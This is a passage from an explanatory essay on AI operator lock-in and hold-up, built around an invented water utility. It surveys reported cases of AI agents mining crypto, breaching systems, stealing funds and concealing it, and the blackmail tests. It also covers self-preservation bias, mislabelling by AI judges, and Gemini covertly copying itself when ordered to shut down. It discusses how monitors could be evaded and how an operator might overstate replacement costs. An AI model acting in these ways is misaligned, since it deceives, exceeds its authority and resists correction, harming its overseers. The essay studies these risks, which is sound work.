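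More verification reduces diversion, but Pinter finds that it doesn't always make people better off. When all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, so each owner gains less than expected. Without a common risk, owners spend slightly too much on verification, and a small coordinated cut would help. With a common risk, extra verification also makes a loss less likely, and the overall effect could be good or bad.

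The result is clearer when firms pay for verification by buying slightly less AI capacity. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful work holds steady while diversion and the risk of a common loss fall. Under the model's conditions, this shift makes people better off. For the water utility, this suggests paying for checks partly by giving the AI operator less to run, though a result about a whole economy doesn't show how much one utility should spend.

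Pinter had no data on how much capacity real AI agents divert, so he asked four AI models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) for plausible figures for an imaginary group of 10,000 software firms, collecting three assessments from each. Their central figures imply that agents would divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and that the yearly chance of a common loss would be between 0.1% and 1.3%. None of the twelve sets of central figures leads to a second, high-diversion outcome.

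This is very weak evidence that diversion is low. The AI models estimated diversion in the absence of common risk, and the calculation added at most 0.13 percentage points to that estimate, so the low result was largely an input, as Pinter acknowledges. He also could not verify the exact model versions. Two of the 36 scenarios that the models proposed imply common-loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. The twelve answers came from four AI models that may have learned from much of the same text, so they are not twelve independent observations. The invented utility's 3% falls inside the range the models gave, but that doesn't make it more realistic.

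### How long detection takes

The utility could try to find the missing 3% by looking at its total spending. Unfortunately, honest costs vary too, because of droughts, cold winters and electricity prices. Suppose the yearly cost has a standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation, of 5% of the budget. If the utility averages its costs over *n* years, the standard error, which measures the remaining uncertainty in the average, is 5/√*n* per cent. A common rule treats an excess as real if it is at least two standard errors. An excess of 3% meets this rule when:

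*n* = (2 × 5/3)² ≈ 11 years

The utility has only six years left with its provider. Over that period, the smallest excess that would meet the rule is about 4.1% of the budget, or roughly 800,000 a year. A provider that takes 600,000 a year would therefore probably not be caught.

If a better comparison removes enough of the honest variation to reduce the yearly noise to 1%, the utility needs only (2 × 1/3)² ≈ 0.44 years, or a little over five months. The waiting time is proportional to the square of the noise, so cutting the noise to a fifth cuts the wait to a twenty-fifth.

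Reducing the noise to 1% is difficult, however. The utility might compare its costs with those of a neighbour that has the same weather and electricity prices. If each utility's costs vary by 5%, the difference between them would vary by 1% only if their correlation were 0.98. At a correlation of 0.9, the difference would vary by about 2.2%, and detection would take a little over two years. Adjusting for rainfall and electricity prices would help further. The utility could also compare its operator with a second AI operator kept as a backup. But if the neighbour uses the same AI operator and also loses 3%, comparing the two utilities will not reveal the loss.

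The calculation assumes that the utility knows what honest operation would cost. If the utility has to estimate this by averaging ten years of old records, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.6%, so a 3% excess would never reach two standard errors, however long the utility watched. The calculation also assumes that the AI operator takes a constant 3%, that one year's variation doesn't affect the next, and that cost data are available for parts of a year. An operator that took more in years when costs were already high would be harder to detect.

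Even when all these assumptions hold, 11 years gives the utility only an even chance of catching the loss, because random variation will put the measured excess below 3% half the time. For an 80% chance, it would need about 22 years, or about 11 months with the better comparison. An honest AI operator would also fail the test about one time in 44, so a single failure would not justify an accusation.

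The AI operator must also have no influence over the check. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a framework for personal AI agents that work for someone over a long period, treats the strength of checking as fixed. It acknowledges that one of its results fails if the agent can influence which channel checks it. A water utility would have this problem if its AI operator wrote the maintenance records that the auditor used.

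Checking individual jobs can be much faster than studying totals. One in ten of the utility's pump inspections is unnecessary, so an independent engineer who can tell a needless inspection from a prudent one would have a 96% chance of finding at least one needless inspection among 30 chosen at random (1 − 0.9³⁰). *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) argues more generally that monitoring works only if the principal can understand what the agent is doing as well as observe it. It also notes that human oversight is costly and suggests matching supervision to the possible harm, so that an agent that designs a library and orders the materials gets more supervision than one that books a holiday.

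### Documented cases

The clearest published case of an AI agent diverting computing power comes from an Alibaba-affiliated team building an agent called ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred over multiple runs.

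The researchers then compared the alert times with their own logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused it. The agent had used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. In another instance, it had opened a hidden connection from a cloud server to an outside address. Neither action was requested in the prompts or needed for the assigned tasks.

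Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes attempted mining, but the paper reports that the agent did divert computing capacity. The team doesn't say how much capacity it lost, how long the mining lasted or whether it produced any money. It is not entirely clear that the agent was ROME. The paper mentions reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, but it describes the incident in a section on preparing training data, and the team used several other models for that work. The researchers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, but they publish weaker evidence for that explanation than for the behaviour itself.

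The team did not depend on the agent in this case, because it was still in training and no service relied on it. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reports that the alarms led to a halt. To divert the capacity, the agent needed access to the servers and a period in which nobody understood what was happening, but it did not need the team to face switching costs.

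OpenAI's agents provide more evidence of concealment, though it is less clear that they diverted resources to a separate purpose. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) describes an August report in which OpenAI said its agents had broken into the company's systems during internal tests and sometimes tried to hide it. Some agents escaped restricted test environments and worked together, and the behaviour culminated in the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classifies that breach as unauthorised resource acquisition because the agent had no legitimate reason to reach the open internet or Hugging Face's servers.

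In a different test, an OpenAI agent stole cryptocurrency to complete its assigned task. According to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, the agent wrote a script to search for accounts whose recovery phrases were public, and took money from one to pay a transaction fee. A water utility could face similar behaviour if its AI operator took capacity from the billing system to keep the pumps running.

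*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a broader collection by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and used some deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

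That is encouraging for a utility that can read its AI operator's logs. It can detect diverted computing power in days from the logs, while detecting it from the budget might take 11 years. Logs would be less useful for detecting a needless pump inspection, because it would appear as an ordinary work order. METR's list also contains only incidents somebody found and reported, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe ones. Eighteen of the 44 incidents came from METR's own evaluations, where researchers were looking for misbehavior.

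The Alibaba paper and the published accounts of the OpenAI incidents show that AI agents can use resources without permission and sometimes conceal it. They give no sign that anyone tolerated this behaviour because replacing the agent would have been too expensive. The claim that lock-in would increase such losses still rests on economic reasoning, and testing it would require comparing similar organisations that differ in how easily they can replace their AI operators.

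## Whether an AI system would exploit its own position

Unlike an agent that secretly mines cryptocurrency, an AI operator that held up the water utility for ends of its own would be using the fact that the utility can't easily do without it. The argument that an AI operator would do this has five premises:

1. The AI operator has lasting aims that the utility does not share.
2. It controls something that the utility cannot replace quickly or cheaply.
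3. It can make the service conditional on getting something, or divert value without asking.
4. Doing so serves its aims better than faithful work does, and better than open conflict.
5. No rival, overseer or replacement takes the gain away.

The conclusion needs all five premises, so a critic only has to refute one. If the premises were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five held would be about 17% (0.7⁵). But they probably aren't independent. A system that can hide its actions from overseers is also better at diverting value, so the combined chance could be well above 17%.

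### Objections to the premises

The argument that an AI operator would exploit its position requires the operator to have a lasting aim, but not feelings or interests. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats the preferences of AI systems as a summary of what they reliably do, and makes no claim about their inner states. The aim could even come from the utility. An AI operator instructed to minimise leakage can't do so once it is switched off, so staying in service helps it follow that instruction, as it would help with almost any other. Steve Omohundro made this point, now called instrumental convergence, in 2008. Many people still doubt that a language model has aims at all, because it continues a text and its behaviour depends on the role that the text gives it. The requirement that the aim be lasting is harder to meet. Exploiting a utility for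 six years takes an aim that persists across tasks and updates, and a model whose behaviour changes with the wording of its prompt may not have one.

The AI operator may also be much easier to replace than its provider, because the provider could install a newer model that uses the same connectors and records. If testing and certifying the newer model cost 3 million, the AI operator's position would be worth at most 3/6 = 0.5 million a year, an eighth of the provider's. But if the AI operator's knowledge of the plant exists only in the model's weights, the operator is like Hart's indispensable mine manager, and replacing it is expensive even for the provider. The strength of the AI operator's position therefore depends heavily on how much of that knowledge the utility has in writing.

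It is also unclear how an AI operator would collect the gains from a hold-up. It has no bank account, and if it openly threatened to stop the pumps unless night-time monitoring ended, engineers would start disconnecting it at once. But it could divert computing power or give bad advice without announcing anything. Suppose the utility asks its AI operator how much a replacement would cost, and the operator says 36 million when the correct figure is 24 million. The utility would then tolerate a surcharge of up to 6 million a year. The provider would collect the money, and the AI operator would stay in service.

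The AI operator usually benefits from faithful work too, because people keep a system that runs the plant well and give it more to run. If a dishonest act would gain the operator 1 unit when undetected and lose it 20 when caught, the act is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. A needless pump inspection might be that hard to detect. The calculation changes once the utility has decided to replace the operator, because good behaviour no longer extends its time in service. Open conflict, such as cutting off a city's water, would provoke a response that a small surcharge or a padded repair bill would not.

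The remaining checks on the AI system are rivals, overseers and the threat of replacement. Lock-in weakens that threat, so the argument depends heavily on whether agents' gains normally stay modest and whether a rival AI system would behave any better.

### Hanson and the agency literature

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who expect AI agents to take a ruinous share have ignored a large body of research. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure, some of them come to seek influence, and people gradually lose control. Hanson reads this as a claim that, as AI agents became more capable, their agency rents would grow so fast that their principals would end up worse off than before.

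Hanson finds it plausible that rents grow roughly in proportion to the size of the activity. An AI operator that wastes 600,000 out of a budget of 20 million would then waste 1.2 million out of 40 million, and the utility would still get about twice as much done. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, and agents who are unusual or can easily coordinate, but Hanson says they have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest rents. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help running a kingdom would do worse on average by choosing abler helpers. He thinks anyone who claims AI is radically different has to explain why.

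Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the same literature and concluded that its models neither confirm nor refute the danger. A standard model assumes that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so it excludes the AI accidents that people fear, which involve actions nobody thought of. Most models also assume that a court will enforce the contract. Few have a principal who is less rational than the agent, and Carlier and Davidson found only two after a long search and conversations with several contract theorists. The results also change a lot with the details of each model, so a modest rent in one setting is weak evidence about the rent in another.

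When asked about his scenario, Christiano said that it did not require unusually high rents. AI systems would earn ordinary rents, and the main harm would come later, from how they used the influence they had built up. Hanson replied that his claim was only about who bears the burden of proof, and that critics can accuse any theory of resting on assumptions.

Hanson is right that intelligence alone doesn't imply large rents, but the difficulties he lists should worry a locked-in utility. Its AI operator is hard to replace, mostly acts out of sight, and produces results that vary with the weather. Agency theory therefore suggests that this operator could take more than an equally intelligent one that the utility could easily replace. The theory doesn't settle whether the operator has any aim that taking more would serve.

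### Whether copies would compete

Competition limits how much agents can gain by exploiting their position, and AI systems should face a lot of it. A provider can start a second copy of a model in minutes, whereas a new engineer needs years of training. If the AI operator uses more computing power than its job requires, the utility could ask for another copy that uses less.

The other copy may not use less, because copies have the same weights and so tend to behave alike in the same situation. Whether they would compete depends on their aims. If each copy aims to keep itself running, only one can have the job, and each has a reason to undercut the other or report its misconduct. If both aim at some outcome in the world, such as keeping models of their kind in service, it does not matter which copy has the job, and neither gains by exposing the other. The two could then cooperate without exchanging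 a message. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or several AI systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) found that models accepted replacement more readily when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of themselves than when it described the successor as a competitor. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that Potter and colleagues have studied cases in which models act to preserve another model, and warns that avoiding shutdown in a test does not demonstrate a motive.

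AI systems that oversee other models can have the same problem. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the models were told that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its 90 calls and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the correct label would no longer train models not to refuse, the error rates fell to 16.7% for Mythos Preview and 3.3% for Opus 4.8.

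The two Claude models were clearly responding to what the label would do, but the judges may have been defending a principle rather than showing loyalty to other copies. The refusals concerned mass surveillance and distress in AI systems, which Claude models often treat as morally important, and the researchers had not searched equally hard for causes that might sway other companies' models. In either case, a utility that used one Claude model to check another would have received the wrong answer.

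Mohseni shows how such oversight could fail across a population of AI systems. Suppose well-behaved systems leave a quarter of the resources to people, misbehaving ones keep everything, and systems spread faster the more they keep. Misbehaving systems then spread unless sanctions take at least a quarter of their resources on average. Monitors that catch half of them and take 40% of what they have would take only 20% on average, which is too little.

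If AI systems from the same population do the monitoring, detection gets worse as misbehaviour spreads. Suppose the monitors would catch half of the misbehaving systems if nearly all the monitors were sound, and take away everything from those they catch. Misbehaving systems then die out if they make up less than half the population, but take over if they make up more.

Similar models can also compete fiercely when people give them opposing aims, as the negotiating agents in Yao and colleagues' experiment did for their assigned companies. So the utility can't assume that copies will collude, or that they will compete just because there are two of them.

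### Mohseni's bargaining model

Mohseni asks whether humanity as a whole could rely on trade with AI systems far more capable than people. The hope is that each side will need the other, so that both stay better off regardless of what the AI systems care about.

His argument depends on two ways of measuring "better off". The no-interaction baseline is how well each side would do without the other, which for people means how well off they were before AI. The disagreement point is how well each side would do if bargaining failed, and it can be much lower. Bargaining protects a party only from falling below its disagreement point, so the water utility, for example, may rationally accept a deal that is better than paying 24 million to leave but worse than never having signed.

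In the model, people get a share *x* of all resources and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI raises *s* to 4, people need only a quarter of the resources for the same payoff, because *sx* is still 1. Mohseni calls the share they need *x*ₕ, which here equals 1/*s*.

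The AI also needs something from people. It is fully productive only if they get at least a share *x̄*, enough to sustain the human work it relies on. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction θ, which measures its independence. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them. An AI that cares nothing for people compares 1 − *x*, its share if it cooperates, with θ, its output if it takes everything and works alone. It gains from cooperation only if *x* is less than 1 − θ. People improve on their former position only if *x* is more than *x*ₕ. Exchange can therefore leave both sides better off only if:

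θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ)

In the example, θ has to stay below 0.75, assuming that a quarter of the resources also sustains the human work the AI needs. At θ = 0.6, any human share between 25% and 40% benefits both sides. At θ = 0.8, the AI would give up at most 20%, which would leave people with a payoff of about 0.55. The condition doesn't depend on the AI's capability, because doubling that capability doubles what the AI produces both with and without people.

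Meeting the condition makes a good bargain possible but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose a tenth of the resources is enough to keep people working, and people would lose 30% of their former payoff if bargaining broke down. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would then offer them little more than 0.44, even at θ = 0.6.

People might also have leverage because they could damage the AI if bargaining failed. To secure their quarter of the resources from a fully independent AI, they would need to be able to destroy more than a quarter of its potential output. If they could destroy 30% today and the AI's capability then doubled, the same damage would be only 15% of its potential output.

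Once people have no leverage left, they depend on how much the AI cares about them. Mohseni finds that the care they need approaches perfect alignment as the AI becomes more capable, provided its appetite for resources also keeps growing. He accepts that this may be false, since an AI with limited goals might leave people alone, and economic growth could make them very cheap to support. He also assumes that AI systems become less dependent on people as they become more capable, which may not happen if new tasks for people keep appearing.

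The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, because the total amount of AI is limited. Mohseni replies that this argument shows only that people add something. To stay as well off as before, they have to add more than the share they need, and the AI must be unable to get the same thing from other people for less.

The model concerns humanity as a whole, so the utility can't use it to decide how much to automate. A plant that lets an AI operator run 75% of its pumps has not reached θ = 0.75, because θ measures how well AI could do without any people. The utility can also turn to courts, other suppliers and the provider, and it can recover from a bad contract, while humanity might not recover from a bad bargain.

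### Contract and property rights for AI systems

In their 2026 article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, as Mohseni describes it, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that giving AI systems legal rights to make contracts and hold property would allow them to trade repeatedly with people, with gains for both.

Paying an AI operator could deter it from cheating by giving it something to lose. Suppose the operator of the waterworks could earn and keep 100,000 a year for honest work. With five years left, getting caught cheating would cost it 500,000 in future income, and a court could also seize its savings. In the final month it would have little future income to lose, so the arrangement works best when both sides expect to keep trading. It also works only if payment influences what the AI system does, which again raises the question of whether the system has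 lasting aims.

Property rights could also make hold-up easier. An AI operator that can own money can benefit from a surcharge, and one that can sign contracts can refuse to renew them. The utility might suffer less secret diversion but face a tougher negotiator.

Mohseni objects that an AI will respect a contract only while further trade is worth more to it than breaking the contract, and the gains from trade disappear as it stops needing people. An AI whose power is growing also can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. Laws could still bind it, but someone would have to enforce them. If the enforcer were another AI, people would depend on how much that AI cared about them.

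The two sides disagree less than they first appear to, because Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AI systems, which they say "may simply not need anything from humans". An AI operator at a waterworks is far from that independent, since it needs electricity, servers and permission to run, and the courts can still take away all three.

### The 2025 blackmail tests

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known test of whether models would use leverage to avoid replacement. Sixteen models played an email agent called Alex at an invented company. Alex read that an executive planned to replace it that day and that he was having an affair. Other emails implied that no one else could stop the replacement in time. In the main version, the researchers also gave Alex the goal of serving American interests, which its successor would not share. In a second version, they removed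 that goal and said that the successor had the same priorities.

| Model | Blackmail rate with replacement and a conflicting goal | Blackmail rate with replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |

Each figure comes from 100 runs. No model blackmailed anyone when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflicting goal, so the models weren't simply misusing whatever secrets they found. GPT-4.1 is an exception to any general claim about self-preservation, because the threat alone had almost no effect on it.

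The rates do not estimate how often blackmail would happen in practice, because Anthropic had repeatedly revised the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave more often and had removed the honest ways for Alex to object. The company knew of no such behaviour in real use. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%.

It is also unclear whether realistic conditions would reduce the rates. In 500 further runs, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. This comparison is hard to interpret because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its decisions.

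Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a drive for self-preservation, from mistaken reasoning that the company needed Alex, or from suspicion of the scenario. A Lawfare analysis argues that the incentives created by the threat of replacement best explain the behaviour, without claiming that the models have true intentions.

The larger difficulty for the question of hold-up is that Alex was easy to replace. It threatened to reveal a secret, which is extortion, and did not use the company's dependence on its work. The researchers did not test whether a model demands more when replacing it costs more.

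*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and judges self-preservation to be "weakly plausible". The label describes the quality of the evidence, not the size of the risk. No study in the review gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. The review adds that fully realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviours may be impossible to run responsibly.

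### Results from 2026

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has passed the blackmail test with a score of zero. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in a longer paper also called *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the earlier failures largely to safety training that consisted mostly of chats without tool use. When given control of an email account, Claude 4 seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in such stories often do.

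Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its average rate of misbehaviour in three tests from 22% to only 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well and seemed to carry over better to unfamiliar situations.

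A model that scores zero on a blackmail test can still have some willingness to blackmail. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Lynch and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. Interfering with a model's internals can have other effects, so 7% may not be its true rate, but the zero probably depended partly on the model recognising the test.

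The experiment by Migliarini and colleagues is closer to a decision the water utility might face. They gave 23 models benchmark scores for a system in use and for a replacement that performed better on average, by at most 5 percentage points. Each model judged 1,000 such cases twice, once playing the system in use and once playing the replacement. The researchers counted a case as self-preservation if the model recommended the system it was playing each time.

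The rate was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20.3% for GPT-5.1, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 77.7% for Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning. Thirteen of the 23 models exceeded 40%. Models playing the system in use often objected that replacing it would bring switching costs and operational risks, although the prompt mentioned none. The same models dismissed those costs when they played the replacement. The bias was strongest when the two systems performed almost equally well, and it usually shrank when models reasoned for longer.

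The experiment may partly measure advocacy, since a model that argues for whichever side the prompt assigns to it would get the same score as one that tries to preserve itself. The distinction matters less to a utility that asks its AI operator whether to renew the contract, because either tendency would bias the advice. The bias would also be harder to notice in that case, because the utility's switching cost is real and the AI operator would only have to exaggerate it. The utility could give the model the same figures again, tell it that it is the replacement, and see whether the advice changes.

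Experiments on shutdown are similarly hard to interpret. Migliarini and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Schlatter and colleagues that AI agents resisted shutdown, and a response by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who argued that conflicting instructions might explain the resistance.

Lynch and colleagues tested models available in the summer of 2026, mostly without threatening to replace them. In one scenario, a research agent objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to withdraw its consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 did something covert in one, while ten other models did nothing covert in a combined 200 runs. With only 20 runs per model, a model with no covert runs could still have a true rate of covert action of up to about 16%. The researchers had also searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and 12 of Gemini 3.1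 Pro's 20 runs included a remark that it might be in a test.

The researchers did include one shutdown case. Gemini's instructions told it to comply gracefully if the person running it ordered a shutdown. When the order came, Gemini copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make more copies. When it was told to remove the backup, it deleted its public request for copies and secretly made another copy elsewhere. The researchers give no rate for this behaviour. The person in the scenario did not depend on Gemini, so Gemini had no service to withhold, and its attempt was closer to escape than to hold-up.

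## Contract terms and rules against hold-up

Most remedies for hold-up bind the provider, because a provider can sign a contract and pay damages. They are much cheaper to obtain early. If the water utility asks for a fixed fee before connecting any pumps, ten bidders compete to offer one. Once the pumps are connected, the provider can charge for the promise, and at an even split the fee would be 12 million a year instead of 10 million.

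### Long contracts and price formulas

A long contract postpones the next negotiation, and a price formula adjusts the fee as costs change in the meantime. Suppose 40% of the utility's fee follows the price of electricity and 60% follows a public wage index. If electricity prices rise by 25% and wages stay level, the fee rises by 10%, from 10 million to 11 million, without renegotiation. The formula should use published prices rather than the provider's own costs. General Motors paid Fisher Body a markup on costs, which according to Klein rewarded waste.

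Formulas fail when costs change in ways nobody foresaw. If cheaper computing cut the provider's costs to 7 million, the utility would still pay 11 million. If new security rules raised those costs to 14 million, the provider would lose 3 million a year and might prefer to stop.

A formula also doesn't cover changes to the service, such as hourly contaminant readings that a regulator might demand. If a replacement system would include the readings anyway, the utility would pay up to 24 million for the change before switching became cheaper. Leaving one essential change out of the formula can therefore give the provider as much bargaining power as it would have with no formula.

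Long contracts are nevertheless common where leaving is expensive. In *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (1987), Paul Joskow examined 277 contracts between American coal suppliers and electric utilities in force in 1979. Some of the power plants stood next to the mine, like Hart's, so coal from elsewhere would have been expensive. After controlling for region and quantity, Joskow found that these plants' contracts were on average more than ten years longer than those of other plants. Contracts for larger yearly quantities were also longer, as were contracts for western coal, which was harder for buyers to replace than eastern coal. In an earlier study of plants beside mines, Joskow had found contracts of 20 to 50 years.

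A sample of contracts in force on one date contains too many long ones, because many short ones have already expired, and this may exaggerate the gap in contract length. But Joskow found the pattern with three separate measures of specificity, which is good evidence that specificity lengthens contracts. It is weaker evidence that the contracts protected anyone. When coal became cheaper in the 1980s, the contracts held, and many utilities went on paying more than the market price under their old formulas.

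### When a written price holds

A written price protects the utility only if the provider can't do better by ignoring it. Suppose the contract fixes the fee at 10 million, and the provider demands 11.5 million anyway and threatens to stop. The utility could leave and sue. If it has a chance *q* of winning damages *D*, leaving costs it *S* − *qD* on average, and the highest surcharge it would pay is:

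*x* = (*S* − *qD*) / *T*

With an even chance of recovering the full 24 million, this comes to (24 − 12)/6 = 2 million a year. The written price halves the ceiling of 4 million, but the utility would still give in to a demand for an extra 1.5 million. The price would protect the utility completely only if the utility were certain to recover everything, and would not protect it at all if it couldn't afford to sue.

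An option can likewise fail to protect the seller if the buyer may let it lapse and then offer less, as with the renegotiable option in Yao and colleagues' games. Once the seller has adapted a unit that nobody else wants, its only alternative to the lower offer is no sale. The option price doesn't change that alternative, so it doesn't affect what the seller will accept.

In economic theory, a contract can sometimes work even if the parties can renegotiate it. Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt showed in 1995 that an option can still bring about efficient investment if it gives the seller the right to deliver at set terms and a court can verify whether the seller delivered. But Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch found in 1999 that a contract may be no better than none when an investment mainly benefits the other party and the two cannot rule out renegotiation.

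These results differ because the investments directly benefit different parties. Che and Hausch's result applies to a seller that adapts a unit to please the buyer. The utility's valve controls save its own electricity, so that investment is easier to protect. If a court would reliably enforce the fee of 10 million, the utility would keep all 15 million in savings, and spending 9 million on the controls would be worthwhile.

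Courts can also refuse to enforce the new bargain. In 1900 a group of fishermen signed on in San Francisco for a salmon season in Alaska, at $50 or $60 each plus two cents a fish. When they arrived, they stopped work and demanded $100. The company's superintendent could not replace them in time, so he agreed, but the company later refused to pay the extra. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), a federal appeals court sided with the company because the men had offered nothing new in return for the raise.

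That rule suits a relationship that ends with the season, but a utility that promises 11.5 million and then pays only 10 million still needs the provider next month. A provider can also avoid the rule by adding a small new service to the deal. The rule doesn't help when the contract has expired and the parties are negotiating a new one.

### Options to buy the system

The utility could also hold an option to buy the system. Suppose it could pay 9 million at any time for a permanent licence to the AI operator, its connectors and its records. Another firm would then run the system for 10 million a year. Leaving the provider would cost 9 million instead of 24 million, and the maximum surcharge would fall to 1.5 million a year.

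The option loses much of its value if the software needs constant updates that only the original provider can write. The appeals court majority in the Pentagon case relied on the same dependence on updates. An option price that both sides set years ahead will also be wrong by the time it matters. If similar systems sell for 2 million by then, the utility won't use its option. If the provider has improved the system and it's now worth 30 million, the utility can still buy it for 9 million. A provider that foresees this will put less work into improving the system, as Hart's mine manager had less reason to make improvements after the power plant bought her mine.

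### Damages and notice

Service measures define the promised quality in numbers, such as an alarm response within ten minutes, and set a penalty for each failure. They are the usual defence against a provider that slows or stops its service. In the earlier example of a sudden stop, the provider expected to gain 15 million at a cost of 8 million, including a penalty of only 3 million. A penalty of 10 million would raise its cost to 15 million and leave it no net gain. The utility could justify that figure in court, because a 20-day stoppage costs it 10 million. It couldn't set the penalty at 100 million, because English and American courts won't enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the interest it protects.

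Suppliers often cap these payments at a fraction of the yearly fee. A 10% cap would limit the provider's penalty to 1 million a year, which would make the threat credible again.

Tying payment to performance measures also distorts the work. A provider that pays a penalty for every hour of low water pressure has reason to run the pumps too hard, which wastes electricity and strains old pipes. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, and a flat fee may work better.

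Longer notice is simpler and, for this utility, worth more. Each month of notice beyond the present six saves the utility 3 million by sparing it a month of manual operation. That lowers the ceiling by 0.5 million a year, so fifteen months' notice would bring it from 8.5 million back down to 4 million. The provider could still do the bare minimum during those months, and a notice clause wouldn't protect the utility from a government order like the one that cut off Fable 5.

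### Help with leaving

An exit assistance clause requires the departing provider to hand over data, explain how it set up the system, and work alongside its successor for a time. Morgan Lewis' *AI & Outsourcing Series*, the law firm's guide for buyers of such services, recommends agreeing on a transition timetable and on rights to documentation, workflows and technical specifications. If this help saved the utility 6 million in rebuilding and testing, leaving would cost 18 million and the ceiling would fall to 3 million a year.

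A contract can easily require 200 hours of an engineer's time, but it is hard to write a clause that makes the engineer helpful. A provider that is about to lose the customer has less reason than before to do more than the contract requires. It also can't write down what it trained into the model's weights. Morgan Lewis also advises companies to avoid unnecessary customisation. Doing so lowers switching costs without depending on anyone's cooperation.

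### Hostages

Williamson proposed a different kind of protection in *Credible Commitments* (1983). Each side gives a "hostage", something it will lose if the relationship breaks down, so that neither gains much by threatening to end it. The server room that the provider might build for the utility would be such a hostage. If the provider would lose *H* million when the utility leaves, an even split gives it a total surcharge of (24 − *H*)/2 million. The surcharge falls to zero when *H* is 24. Above that, the utility could push the fee below cost, so a sensible provider would refuse to go that far.

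A good hostage is something the party giving it values but the party holding it has almost no use for. The utility has no use for a server room full of the provider's equipment, so it gains nothing by provoking a breakdown of the contract. If it held a cash deposit instead, it might be tempted to find an excuse to keep the money.

Hostages that expose both sides equally at the start of a contract may no longer do so by the first renewal. Server equipment may be worth little after five years, while the utility's switching cost keeps growing as staff retire and engineers add connectors.

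### Rebidding

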